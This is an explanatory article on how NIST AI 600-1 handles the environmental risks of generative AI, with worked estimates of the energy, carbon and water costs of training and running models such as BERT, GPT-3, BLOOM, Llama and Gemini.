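# Environmental impacts of generative AI in NIST AI 600-1: energy, carbon and water

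## What NIST AI 600-1 says about environmental impacts

NIST AI 600-1 is guidance on the risks of generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images, audio or video. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published it in July 2024. It lists environmental harm as one of twelve risks. Generative models run on specialized chips in data centers, which use electricity around the clock and often water for cooling. Burning fuel to generate that electricity releases carbon dioxide, and so do manufacturing the chips and constructing the buildings. Models need computing both for training, which sets their parameters (the numbers that determine their output), and for inference, which is running the trained model to answer a request.

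### The framework and the profile

The document builds on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework that NIST released in January 2023 after Congress called for one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the handling of AI risk into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (find the risks in their context), measure (assess them) and manage (respond to them). Each function has categories and subcategories.

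In NIST's vocabulary, a profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. NIST wrote this one because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is 60 pages long and consists mostly of descriptions of the twelve risks and tables of a little over 200 suggested actions. Each action has an identifier and one or more tags for the risks it concerns. In the identifier MS-2.12-003, MS stands for the measure function, 2.12 for the subcategory and 003 for the third action in it.

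Environmental impacts are the fifth of the twelve generative AI (GAI) risks that NIST lists. NIST defines them as "impacts due to high compute resource utilization in training or operating GAI models", together with related outcomes that may harm ecosystems. Because the definition is based on computing use, it excludes harm that people do with a model's output. It is less clear whether it includes chip manufacturing. In a footnote, NIST offers one way of grouping the twelve risks, which places environmental impacts among the "ecosystem / societal" risks, alongside data privacy and intellectual property. That grouping suits a harm that builds up across many systems, most of which contribute only a little.

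### Section 2.5, claim by claim

NIST describes the risk in section 2.5, in three paragraphs totaling about 150 words. It supports most of the claims with links to studies, given in the same order as the claims.

NIST first says that generative systems take a lot of resources, then that their energy use and emissions vary with the stage of work (pre-training a model on a large body of data, fine-tuning it for a narrower purpose, or inference), the type of content, the hardware and the task. For this second claim it links to *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (2023), by Wang and colleagues. BERT is a 2018 text model used mainly to classify and label text, so a study of it can provide evidence about stage, hardware and task, but little about type of content. The claim is still sound, and it means that readers need to know all four things about any two energy figures for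 "AI" before they can compare them.

The section's only number is NIST's estimate that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. NIST calls this a current estimate but links to a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The paper's figure is for an automated search through many model designs, not one ordinary training run. NIST also doesn't specify whether a flight means the whole aircraft's emissions or one passenger's share. Strubell and colleagues meant one passenger's share, which on a full airliner is less than a hundredth of the total.

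NIST reports that during inference, generative tasks such as summarizing text use more energy and emit more carbon than tasks such as classifying text. The finding comes from *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), by Luccioni and colleagues. NIST does not say how large the difference is.

In the last paragraph, NIST says that smaller models made by distillation or compression could lower the impact of inference, but that training and tuning them also has an impact. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, and compression shrinks a trained model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. The paragraph links to Rafat and colleagues' *Mitigating carbon footprint for knowledge distillation based deep learning model compression* (2023).

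NIST AI 600-1 states, "Currently there is no agreed upon method to estimate environmental impacts from GAI," and appears to link to no source for this claim. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. By that definition, an organization that cannot estimate the size of an environmental impact cannot rank it against the other eleven risks.

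### From chip energy to carbon

The units help explain why agreement is hard. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand kilowatt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It is high where coal plants supply the grid and low where dams, nuclear reactors or wind farms do.

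Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power conversion and lighting add a fifth to the energy of the computing itself. Take a job whose chips and servers use 1,000 kWh at that PUE, on a grid with a carbon intensity of 0.4 kg:

1,000 kWh × 1.2 = 1,200 kWh; 1,200 kWh × 0.4 kg CO2e per kWh = 480 kg CO2e

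The estimate depends on choices made at each step. Metering only the AI chips gives too low a starting number because it leaves out the general-purpose processors, memory and network equipment around them. Location-based emissions are calculated from the carbon intensity of the local grid's actual mix, while market-based emissions take into account the clean-energy contracts that the company has bought. If the operator in the example has bought wind power for all 1,200 kWh, its market-based emissions are zero, but its location-based emissions are still 480 kg.

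Neither total includes embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and the buildings. To add them, an estimator has to assume how many years a chip will be used and how much of that time to attribute to one job. A footprint figure's measurement boundary is the list of what it includes and excludes. NIST proposed no boundary, so two organizations could follow the profile in good faith and publish figures that aren't comparable.

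### The suggested actions

Four of the 200-odd actions carry the tag "Environmental", the fewest for any of the twelve risks:

- MS-2.11-003: identify the groups of people, or the ecosystems, that a generative system might affect, by engaging directly with the communities concerned.
- MS-2.12-002: document the expected environmental impacts of developing, maintaining and deploying a model as part of product design decisions.
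- MS-2.12-003: measure or estimate environmental impacts, such as energy and water consumption, for training, fine-tuning and deployment, and check the trade-off between resources at inference and extra resources in training.
- MS-2.12-004: verify that carbon capture or offset programs work, and address concerns about greenwashing, the practice of making a product look cleaner than it is.

The neighboring action MS-2.12-001 seems to belong with them because it is a suggestion to assess safety to physical environments, but NIST tagged it for dangerous, violent or hateful content. In MP-1.1-002, which is about understanding how people will use a system and is tagged for bias, NIST also lists the physical environment among the things a system might affect.

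MS-2.12-003 places the greatest demands on an organization and contains the profile's only mention of water. Section 2.5, which describes the risk, covers energy and carbon but not water. Water consumption is the water taken from a source that does not return to it, mostly because it evaporates.

The trade-off in the same action depends on how many requests the model serves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distilling a model takes an extra 100 MWh and that the smaller model then saves 0.1 watt-hours per request. The savings equal the extra training energy after a billion requests. A popular chatbot may reach that number quickly, but a specialized tool inside one company may never reach it. An organization therefore needs a forecast of use as well as the two energy measurements, and NIST gives no guidance on making one.

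For each subcategory, NIST lists the kinds of work to which the actions are relevant. The list for 2.12 includes deployment, impact assessment, and operation and monitoring, but not AI development or procurement, even though the developer has the records of a training run. A company that rents access to someone else's model would have to get the figures from its supplier. The University of Utah's *Environmental Considerations of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for people who use these tools, notes that providers rarely have a duty or an incentive to disclose energy figures, and calls tracing carbon and water impacts nearly impossible. In practice, many of the profile's readers will only be able to estimate the impacts they are asked to "measure or estimate".

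MS-2.12-004 covers checks on carbon capture and offsets. An offset is a payment for someone else to avoid or remove emissions, and it is worth checking because it achieves nothing if the reduction would have happened anyway. But NIST leaves out clean-energy contracts, even though such a contract cut the emissions in the example above from 480 kg to zero.

MS-2.11-003 covers ecosystems, although it is listed in the subcategory on fairness and bias. It is the only one of the four actions that directs attention to a particular place and the people in it. For a data center that draws on a strained aquifer, it would mean talking to the others who depend on it.

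All four actions belong to the measure function. An organization could carry them all out, discover a very large footprint, leave it unchanged and still have done everything NIST suggests under this tag. NIST set no threshold for energy, carbon or water, chose no metric and created no duty to report. The profile is voluntary, which explains the missing duty but not the other omissions, since NIST suggested such tools for other risks. In GV-1.3-002, tagged for weapons information, false output and dangerous content, it advises organizations to set minimum thresholds before approving a system for deployment. In MG-4.1-005, tagged for bias and human interaction with AI, it advises them to share transparency reports. The nearest thing to a fallback is MS-1.1-009, a general suggestion to document the risks an organization cannot measure and explain why it cannot.

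NIST's account of how it wrote the profile may explain much of this. A public working group informed the text, and NIST limited the group's focus to four considerations: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. NIST writes that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations", which did not include the environment. The length of a risk's description is a poor guide to how many actions address it, because NIST's section on intellectual property is even shorter than the one on environmental impacts, yet more than twenty actions carry the intellectual property tag. Copyright fit more naturally than electricity into discussions of provenance and governance. NIST left room for later versions to add subcategories, risks and actions.

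### Status since January 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed NIST to write the profile. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, and it changed no organization's obligations because the profile had never been binding. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the document in June 2026.

The AI RMF, the framework above it, is in more doubt. On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. The plan told the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, to revise the AI RMF and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The quotation is from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. NIST names the same three subjects in a notice at the top of its online framework,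 which confirms that the instruction covers climate change.

The instruction's effect on the environmental risk is harder to determine. The instruction applies to the framework and does not mention the profile. Read literally, it would remove nothing from section 2.5 or the four actions, because the phrase "climate change" does not appear in NIST AI 600-1. NIST also uses other terms in the framework's executive summary, where it refers to the environment, the planet and sustainability. The instruction fits the framework loosely on misinformation too, which the framework does not specifically mention, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research center. The profile does discuss misinformation at length. If NIST reads the instruction as covering whole subjects, it could drop subcategory 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability, which would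 leave three of the four environmental actions without a corresponding subcategory in the framework.

NIST had not publicly settled the matter by autumn 2026. In August its notice still read "a revised version is in progress". In April it had released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. It has also renamed its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which still linked to the framework when NIST last modified it on September 30, 2026. No revised framework or profile appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the July 2024 text remains current.

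## The energy and carbon cost of training a model

The carbon emissions attributed to training a model depend first on what is counted. Some published figures cover only the electricity for the final run, which produced the parameters the developer released. Others also include most of the following: earlier trial runs to choose settings, some of which crash; the power machines draw while idle between jobs; the emissions from making the machines; and, for a few projects, neural architecture search, an automated search over many candidate designs. The wider count may be two or three times the narrow one for a large model, and can be two thousand times as high for a small research model.

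### The training formula

The usual formula for a run's electricity is:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

Multiplying that energy by the carbon intensity gives the emissions.

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) applied a version of this method to then-current language models. They ran each model for up to a day, mostly on a single graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing), and sampled the power draw of the GPU, the general-purpose processor and the memory. They took the full training times and the number of chips from other people's reports. They used a PUE of 1.58, the 2018 global average for data centers, and a carbon intensity of 0.954 lb (0.43 kg) per kWh, the US average.

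Their entry for BERT has 64 GPUs drawing 12,041.51 watts together for 79.2 hours:

12.04151 kW × 79.2 h × 1.58 = 1,507 kWh; 1,507 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh = 1,438 lb CO2e

That is about 650 kg. The estimate is for NVIDIA's repeat of BERT's training, not Google's original, which took four days on 16 of Google's own chips, called TPUs. Strubell and colleagues had no public data on how much power a TPU draws, so they used the chips and hours from NVIDIA's run.

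The method is less precise than the two decimal places on the wattage suggest. For another model in the study, the Transformer (big), Strubell and colleagues reported 189 watts per GPU. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) measured 296 watts for the same model on the same type of GPU, including everything in the rack, such as fans, power supplies and network switches.

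Strubell and colleagues also added up the computing time and emissions involved in developing a model, using the logs of a 2018 research project that built a system for analyzing grammar. Over 172 days the project ran 4,789 training jobs, which lasted from three minutes (indicating a crash) to nine days. Together they took 9,998 days of GPU time, or about 60 GPUs running continuously throughout the project. Training the system once emitted 39 lb of CO2e, but with all the tuning and experiments the total was 78,468 lb, about 2,000 times as much.

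### Where the 300 flights came from

NIST's figure of 300 flights traces back to a table in the same paper, which lists 626,155 lb of CO2e for a Transformer "w/ neural architecture search" and 1,984 lb for one passenger's return trip, a ratio of 316. The Transformer is the neural network design on which today's language models are based. The table also lists 192 lb for training the "big" version once without a search, which is about a tenth of the emissions from one passenger's trip.

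The larger number is an estimate for a search Google researchers ran to find a better design, which they named the Evolved Transformer. They reported the search took 979 million training steps. An ordinary run of the Transformer (big) takes 300,000, so Strubell and colleagues in effect multiplied the estimate for one run by about 3,260.

Patterson and colleagues, several of them at Google, showed that this multiplication was wrong because each step in the search took much less computation. To save time, the researchers who ran the search had tested candidate designs on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. The proxy used a smaller Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and processed an eighth as much data per step. Together, these differences make the 2019 estimate of 284 metric tons (t) 18.7 times too high, even for an organization with average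 equipment. The corrected total is 15.2 t.

The rest of the correction is specific to Google. Its TPUs did 3.3 times as much of this work per watt as the GPUs Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and its data center had a PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58. With these changes, the search comes to 7.5 MWh and 3.2 t, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate and equal to about three passenger trips.

Some of the paper's authors ran the search themselves, so they had records that no outsider had, but also an interest in reporting a low number. They published each step of the calculation, however, and they thank Strubell for suggestions on the paper. A reader who distrusts the adjustments for Google's equipment can use the estimate without them, 15.2 t, which is still a small fraction of the original figure.

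Even a correct total for the search would be a poor measure of what it takes to train one model, because many models can use the design that a search finds. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot model. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this cut the emissions from training Meena by about 48 t, roughly 15 times what the search had emitted. They also criticize the popular press for presenting the search estimate as the emissions from training a single model. NIST made the same mistake three years after Patterson and colleagues published their correction.

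### GPT-3 and the flight comparison

The Transformer (big) has 213 million parameters, so it is a poor guide to large language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. OpenAI had published the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, 3.14 × 10^23, and gave Patterson and colleagues the speed and power draw of its GPUs and the data center's PUE. They calculated from these figures that training used 1,287 MWh. At the US average carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kWh, that amounts to 552 t of emissions.

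One passenger's round trip emits an estimated 1.2 t, which is the emissions of an average flight on the route divided by the number of occupied seats. Training GPT-3 therefore emitted about as much as 460 passenger trips, or a little over three round trips by a whole airliner. With the 0.9 t per passenger that Strubell and colleagues used, it would be about 610 passenger trips.

NIST's figure of 300 flights was thus far too high for the model in the cited table and too low for GPT-3, which was already four years old when NIST published the profile. It was also too high for Google's T5, a large model from the same period as GPT-3. Training T5, which has 11 billion parameters, used 86 MWh and emitted 47 t, equivalent to about 39 passenger trips.

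### BLOOM: idle machines and manufacture

Most of the figures so far cover only the electricity used for the computation itself. A study led by Luccioni also counted other emissions from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration's own paper, reports the results. The final run used 433 MWh of electricity, which emitted 25 t. Idle consumption, the power the computing cluster drew without doing the run's calculations, added 45 t, and manufacturing the equipment added 11 t. The run's electricity therefore accounted for less than a third of the 81 t total.

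The idle share is probably the least certain of the three, because it depends on a judgment about how much of a shared machine's idle time to assign to one project. Published totals for BLOOM range from 50 to 80 tonnes, according to *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

BLOOM and GPT-3 are almost the same size, but training GPT-3 emitted 22 times as much carbon. It used three times as much electricity, which was also more than seven times as carbon-intensive. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first of its Llama language models, puts the carbon intensity of BLOOM's grid at 0.057 kg per kWh. Meta's researchers compared models at the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh so that location would not affect the ranking. At that rate, training BLOOM on 433 MWh would have emitted about 167 t. Because a low carbon figure can result from either an efficient run or a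 clean grid, readers also need the energy figure to tell which.

The BLOOM team also estimated that the final run produced about 37% of the whole project's emissions. Intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work produced the other 63%. The developers of OPT, a comparable model from Meta, had estimated their total at roughly twice the emissions of the final run. These ratios are far below the 2,000 of the grammar project. Patterson and colleagues suggest this is because a large model can take a month to train, which makes it impractical to repeat the full run many times, so developers do most of their experiments on smaller tasks. For large models, multiplying the final run's emissions by two or three is a reasonable way to account for development, though this range is based on very few projects.

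### Newer open models

Emissions from training the largest open models have since risen well above GPT-3's. The disclosed figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is 8,930 t, equal to about 7,400 passenger trips. Smaller models can still have small footprints. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a model trained on a newer partition of the Jean Zay supercomputer. The run took 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the partition's yearly capacity, so the assessment assigns it 5% of the partition's yearly footprint. That footprint includes refrigerant leaks and the manufacture of the computers, storage, power and cooling equipment. The run's share comes to 21.1 t, plus about 76 cubic meters of water consumed on site.

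| Model | Emissions (t CO2e) | What the figure covers | Passenger trips at 1.2 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (big) | 0.09 | Estimated electricity of one run | 0.07 |
| T5 | 47 | Electricity of the final run | 39 |
| GPT-3 | 552 | Estimated electricity of the final run | 460 |
| BLOOM | 25 | Electricity of the final run | 21 |
| BLOOM | 81 | The same, with idle power and manufacture | 68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,900 | Training, as disclosed by the developer | 1,600 |
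| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | Training, as disclosed by the developer | 7,400 |
| Lucie 7B | 21 | Electricity, refrigerant leaks and manufacture | 18 |

The figures for the two Llama models come from *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the training emissions of open models as a group. It covers the 5,227 models downloaded more than 5,000 times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Training these models had emitted about 60,000 t (± 24,000 t) by August 2025. Llama 3.1 405B alone accounts for about a seventh of the total.

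Few developers disclose everything the training formula requires, so Wang and colleagues adapted the method to whatever data they could find:

- If the developer gave the hardware and the hours, or other equally good data, they calculated the emissions directly. They put the error at 5–15%.
- If they knew only the number of operations, they estimated the emissions from a statistical relationship among better-documented models. The error rises to 40–70%.
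- If they had only the number of parameters, or nothing at all, they used a cruder relationship or the average of similar models. Here the error is 90–150%.

For language models, the number of operations was usually calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. About half of the models in the initial set fell into the worst-documented group, but these produced only 7% of the emissions, which kept the error on the total to about 40%.

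Wang and colleagues then compared their estimates with the emissions figures that developers had published for 292 models. After they dropped the most extreme cases, half of the estimates were within 32% of the published figure and 74% were within a factor of two. They estimated 8,176 t for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the disclosed figure, but 1,010 t for Llama 3 70B, little more than half the disclosed figure.

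The developers' figures contain errors too. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of them as implausible. The figure for one 7-billion-parameter model was 5,380 t, almost ten times GPT-3's emissions, although training it took about a hundredth of the computation. Another model's figure was low enough to imply about one second of work by a single GPU.

The 60,000 t covers only the training of released models. It leaves out closed models, abandoned experiments and hardware manufacturing, so Wang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound.

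### An estimate for a run of 10^26 operations

Developers of closed models often publish neither energy use nor hours of training. An outsider can still estimate both from the number of operations. The example here uses 10^26, about 300 times GPT-3's total and a common threshold in AI regulation. Most of its assumptions are those of Wang and colleagues:

- The chips are NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and reach 45% of that in practice.
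- Each GPU draws 600 watts, and the equipment around it adds 20%.
- The data center's PUE is 1.2.
- The carbon intensity is 0.385 kg per kWh, the US average in Meta's LLaMA paper.

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.45) = 2.25 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or 62.4 million GPU-hours

62.4 million hours × 0.6 kW × 1.2 × 1.2 = about 54,000 MWh

54,000 MWh × 0.385 kg per kWh = about 21,000 t CO2e

That would take about 29,000 GPUs running for 90 days, and the emissions would equal those of about 17,000 passenger trips. If the GPUs reached only 30% of their top speed while drawing the same power, energy use and emissions would both be 50% higher. If the final run accounts for 37% of the project's emissions, as it did for BLOOM, the whole project would emit about 56,000 tonnes, excluding emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

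Scaling up from GPT-3's energy per operation would put the same run at about 410,000 MWh, nearly eight times as much, because the H100 does far more computation per watt than the GPUs of 2020.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Some of the models below 10^26 operations set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). On the assumptions above, training a leading model can therefore emit less than 21,000 t, and outside carbon estimates based on an inflated operation count are too high by the same proportion.

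The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more, as a commenter points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. According to the same discussion, Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Other developers may need more computing for similar results. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report.

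Publishing the number of operations would remove much of the uncertainty in emissions estimates. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the number of operations accounts for 66% of the variance in estimated emissions, hardware and data-center efficiency for 27%, and the electricity grid for only 7%. But they assumed that the grid's carbon intensity was known to within 10%. An outsider who doesn't know where a model was trained can be much further off. The 2025 study of rising impacts estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 t, at least two and a half times the published totals, because of its assumptions about the location and the electricity mix. The 54,000 MWh for the run of 10^26 operations would emit about 3,100 t on BLOOM's grid and 24,000 t at the world average carbon intensity.

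## The energy and water cost of running a model

A developer trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so a small amount of energy per request can add up to more than training used. The usual unit for the energy of a single request is the watt-hour (Wh), a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour.

### What determines the energy of a request

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, with a round of computation for each, so longer answers use more energy. Larger models generally use more energy per token. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters uses about 18 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion, according to *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026). Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, produce about 18 times as many tokens as standard models on the same task, and their energy use rises almost in proportion.

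The energy used per response also depends on how many requests a chip processes together, because the energy of reading the model's parameters from memory is spread over the whole batch. On NVIDIA's H100, the energy per response falls by a factor of about 3.5 when the batch grows from 4 requests to 64. A busy commercial service can therefore be more efficient than a laboratory test of the same model. However, the operator has to keep spare machines running for surges in demand, and these use power while idle.

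An energy estimate can depend as much on what the measurement includes as on the model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B. One implies about 1.7 Wh per request and the other about 0.28 Wh, a sixfold difference.

### The measurements behind NIST's claim

NIST's claim that generative tasks use more energy than classification comes from *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024; first released in 2023). The researchers tested 88 models on 10 tasks, using a server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Amazon data center in Oregon. They ran each model ten times on 1,000 inputs from each of several datasets, while software recorded the energy used by the GPUs, CPUs and memory. The models processed one input at a time, and the figures exclude cooling and other building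 overhead.

| Task | Mean energy per 1,000 requests (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.002 |
| Finding an answer in a given text | 0.003 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.003 |
| Labeling the words in a text | 0.004 |
| Image classification | 0.007 |
| Object detection | 0.038 |
| Text generation | 0.047 |
| Summarization | 0.049 |
| Image captioning | 0.063 |
| Image generation | 2.907 |

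Summarizing a text took roughly 25 times as much energy as classifying one. Energy use varied so much among the image models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The least efficient used 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images. Luccioni and colleagues also found that general-purpose models emitted more carbon than specialized ones when doing simple tasks. Judging whether a text was positive or negative emitted 0.32 g of CO2e per 1,000 requests with a small specialized model and 4.67 g with BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose one.

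The absolute numbers are now out of date. The text generation task produced only ten tokens per request, whereas a chatbot's answer is often hundreds of tokens long, and the largest general-purpose model tested had 11 billion parameters.

Luccioni and colleagues also calculated when the energy of running a model overtakes the energy of training it. BLOOMz-7B took 51,686 kWh to train and 7,571 kWh to fine-tune, and each request used about 0.0001 kWh:

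(51,686 + 7,571) kWh ÷ 0.0001 kWh = about 593 million requests

For the smallest model in the family, the figure was 205 million. Popular services now pass such totals quickly. According to *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates (Bahi, 2026), OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At that rate and 0.34 Wh per message, inference would take about 159 days to match the 54,000 MWh estimated above for a training run of 10^26 operations.

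### Figures from Google, OpenAI and Mistral

Three developers published figures for their own chatbots in the summer of 2025. They counted different things.

| | Google, Gemini | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Mistral, Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Median text prompt | Average query | A 400-token response |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g CO2e, market-based | Not published | 1.14 g CO2e, location-based |
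| Water | 0.26 mL | 0.32 mL | 45 mL |
| Water used to generate electricity | Excluded | Not stated | Apparently included |
| Hardware manufacture | In the carbon figure only | Not stated | Included |

Google's estimate of energy per prompt is the best documented. Elsworth and colleagues metered the machines that served Gemini in May 2025 and divided their energy use by the number of prompts. Of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh and building overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers would have given 0.10 Wh. The researchers excluded training, data storage, the external network and users' devices.

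To get the median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt of the day. The service's total energy can be calculated by multiplying the number of prompts by the mean, but not by the median, and the two can differ widely. In a hypothetical case where 60% of prompts go to a light model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a heavy one averaging 5 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is 2.14 Wh.

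OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water. He didn't say how these figures were calculated or what they covered. The two figures work out to just under a liter of water per kilowatt-hour. That is typical of cooling alone and well below what US power plants consume on average, so the water figure probably leaves out electricity generation.

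Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarizes a life-cycle study of the Mistral Large 2 model. Two outside consultancies reviewed the study, which covers the manufacture of servers but not users' devices. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the study, attributes a significant share of the footprint to hardware but says limited data make this share hard to measure precisely.

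### The dispute over Google's method

Two researchers whose work Google had cited objected to its paper within days, as Justine Calma reported in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* for The Verge. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam said that Google had ignored the water that power plants use, reported only market-based carbon emissions, and compared its median with other people's averages. Ren also criticized the company for not publishing the length of the prompts.

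Readers can correct for the first two omissions. US power plants consume an average of about 3.1 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, which adds 0.75 mL to Google's 0.26 mL, for a total of about 1 mL. Elsworth and colleagues give Google's 2024 carbon emission factors as 94 g per kWh market-based and 345 g location-based. Using the location-based factor raises the footprint from 0.03 g to about 0.09 g, which is still only a twelfth of Mistral's figure. Without an energy figure from Mistral, outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the model, the length of the answer or the manufacture of the hardware.

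The objection to the median is harder to answer because Google published neither the mean nor the distribution. Elsworth and colleagues defend the choice by saying that a few very heavy prompts distort the mean and that these outliers vary a lot over time. This is a fair reason to use the median to describe a typical prompt, but the median is still unsuitable for estimating Google's total.

Google called the Riverside research "flawed" and said it aimed for a clear, measurable and repeatable method, according to ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*. Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* objected that The Verge's headline would reinforce a mistaken belief that chatbot prompts add significantly to a person's water footprint. At 1 mL per prompt, Masley is right about individual users, but the researchers are also right that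 Google left out most of the water.

### Reasoning, video and agents

Simple prompts now use much less energy. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that the energy used per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Google's median energy use per prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues credit most of that drop to better models, though moving the typical user to a smaller model would also lower this median.

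The IEA also found that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks. A task that uses a thousand times as much energy offsets three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains.

Bahi collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them so that they all cover the server and building overhead but not idle machines or manufacturing. Most come from models of energy use, and only 22 are direct measurements.

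| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The chat figure is fairly secure because five estimates for mainstream services, including Google's and OpenAI's, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The other figures are much less secure. A single modeling study supplies nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure, and the video figure comes from open models because no provider has published measurements for a leading closed one. The agent figures come from two analysts, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who applied estimated energy per token to logs of their own use.

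An agent works toward a goal in many steps, calling the model at each step and often using other software in between. Each call includes a growing record of earlier steps. Providers store, or cache, the results of processing earlier text so that the model can reuse them with little computation, but none discloses how much energy caching uses.

Suppose that one task involves 2 million cached tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Couch's estimates, as Bahi lists them, are 39, 390 and 1,950 Wh per million tokens respectively:

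(2 × 39) + (0.1 × 390) + (0.02 × 1,950) = 156 Wh

Half of that energy goes to processing cached text. Hausfather considered values for cached tokens from 1% to 25% of the energy of new input, a range that would move the total from 86 to 273 Wh. The other rates are uncertain too. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) starts from an estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long GPT-5 request with heavy reasoning and derives rates about five times Couch's, which would put the same task at about 750 Wh.

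Direct measurements support the direction, if not the exact multiple. In tests on software engineering tasks, *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use generally rose with the complexity of the agent set-up. The version without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent version used the least in none.

Energy per request is also a poor measure for an agent that fails and tries again. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a proposed alternative, energy per successful goal, which divides the energy of all attempts by the number of goals achieved. An agent can use less energy per goal than a single model call if it uses a tool instead of generating a long text. Agents still have no standard energy benchmark, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

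### How running a model uses water

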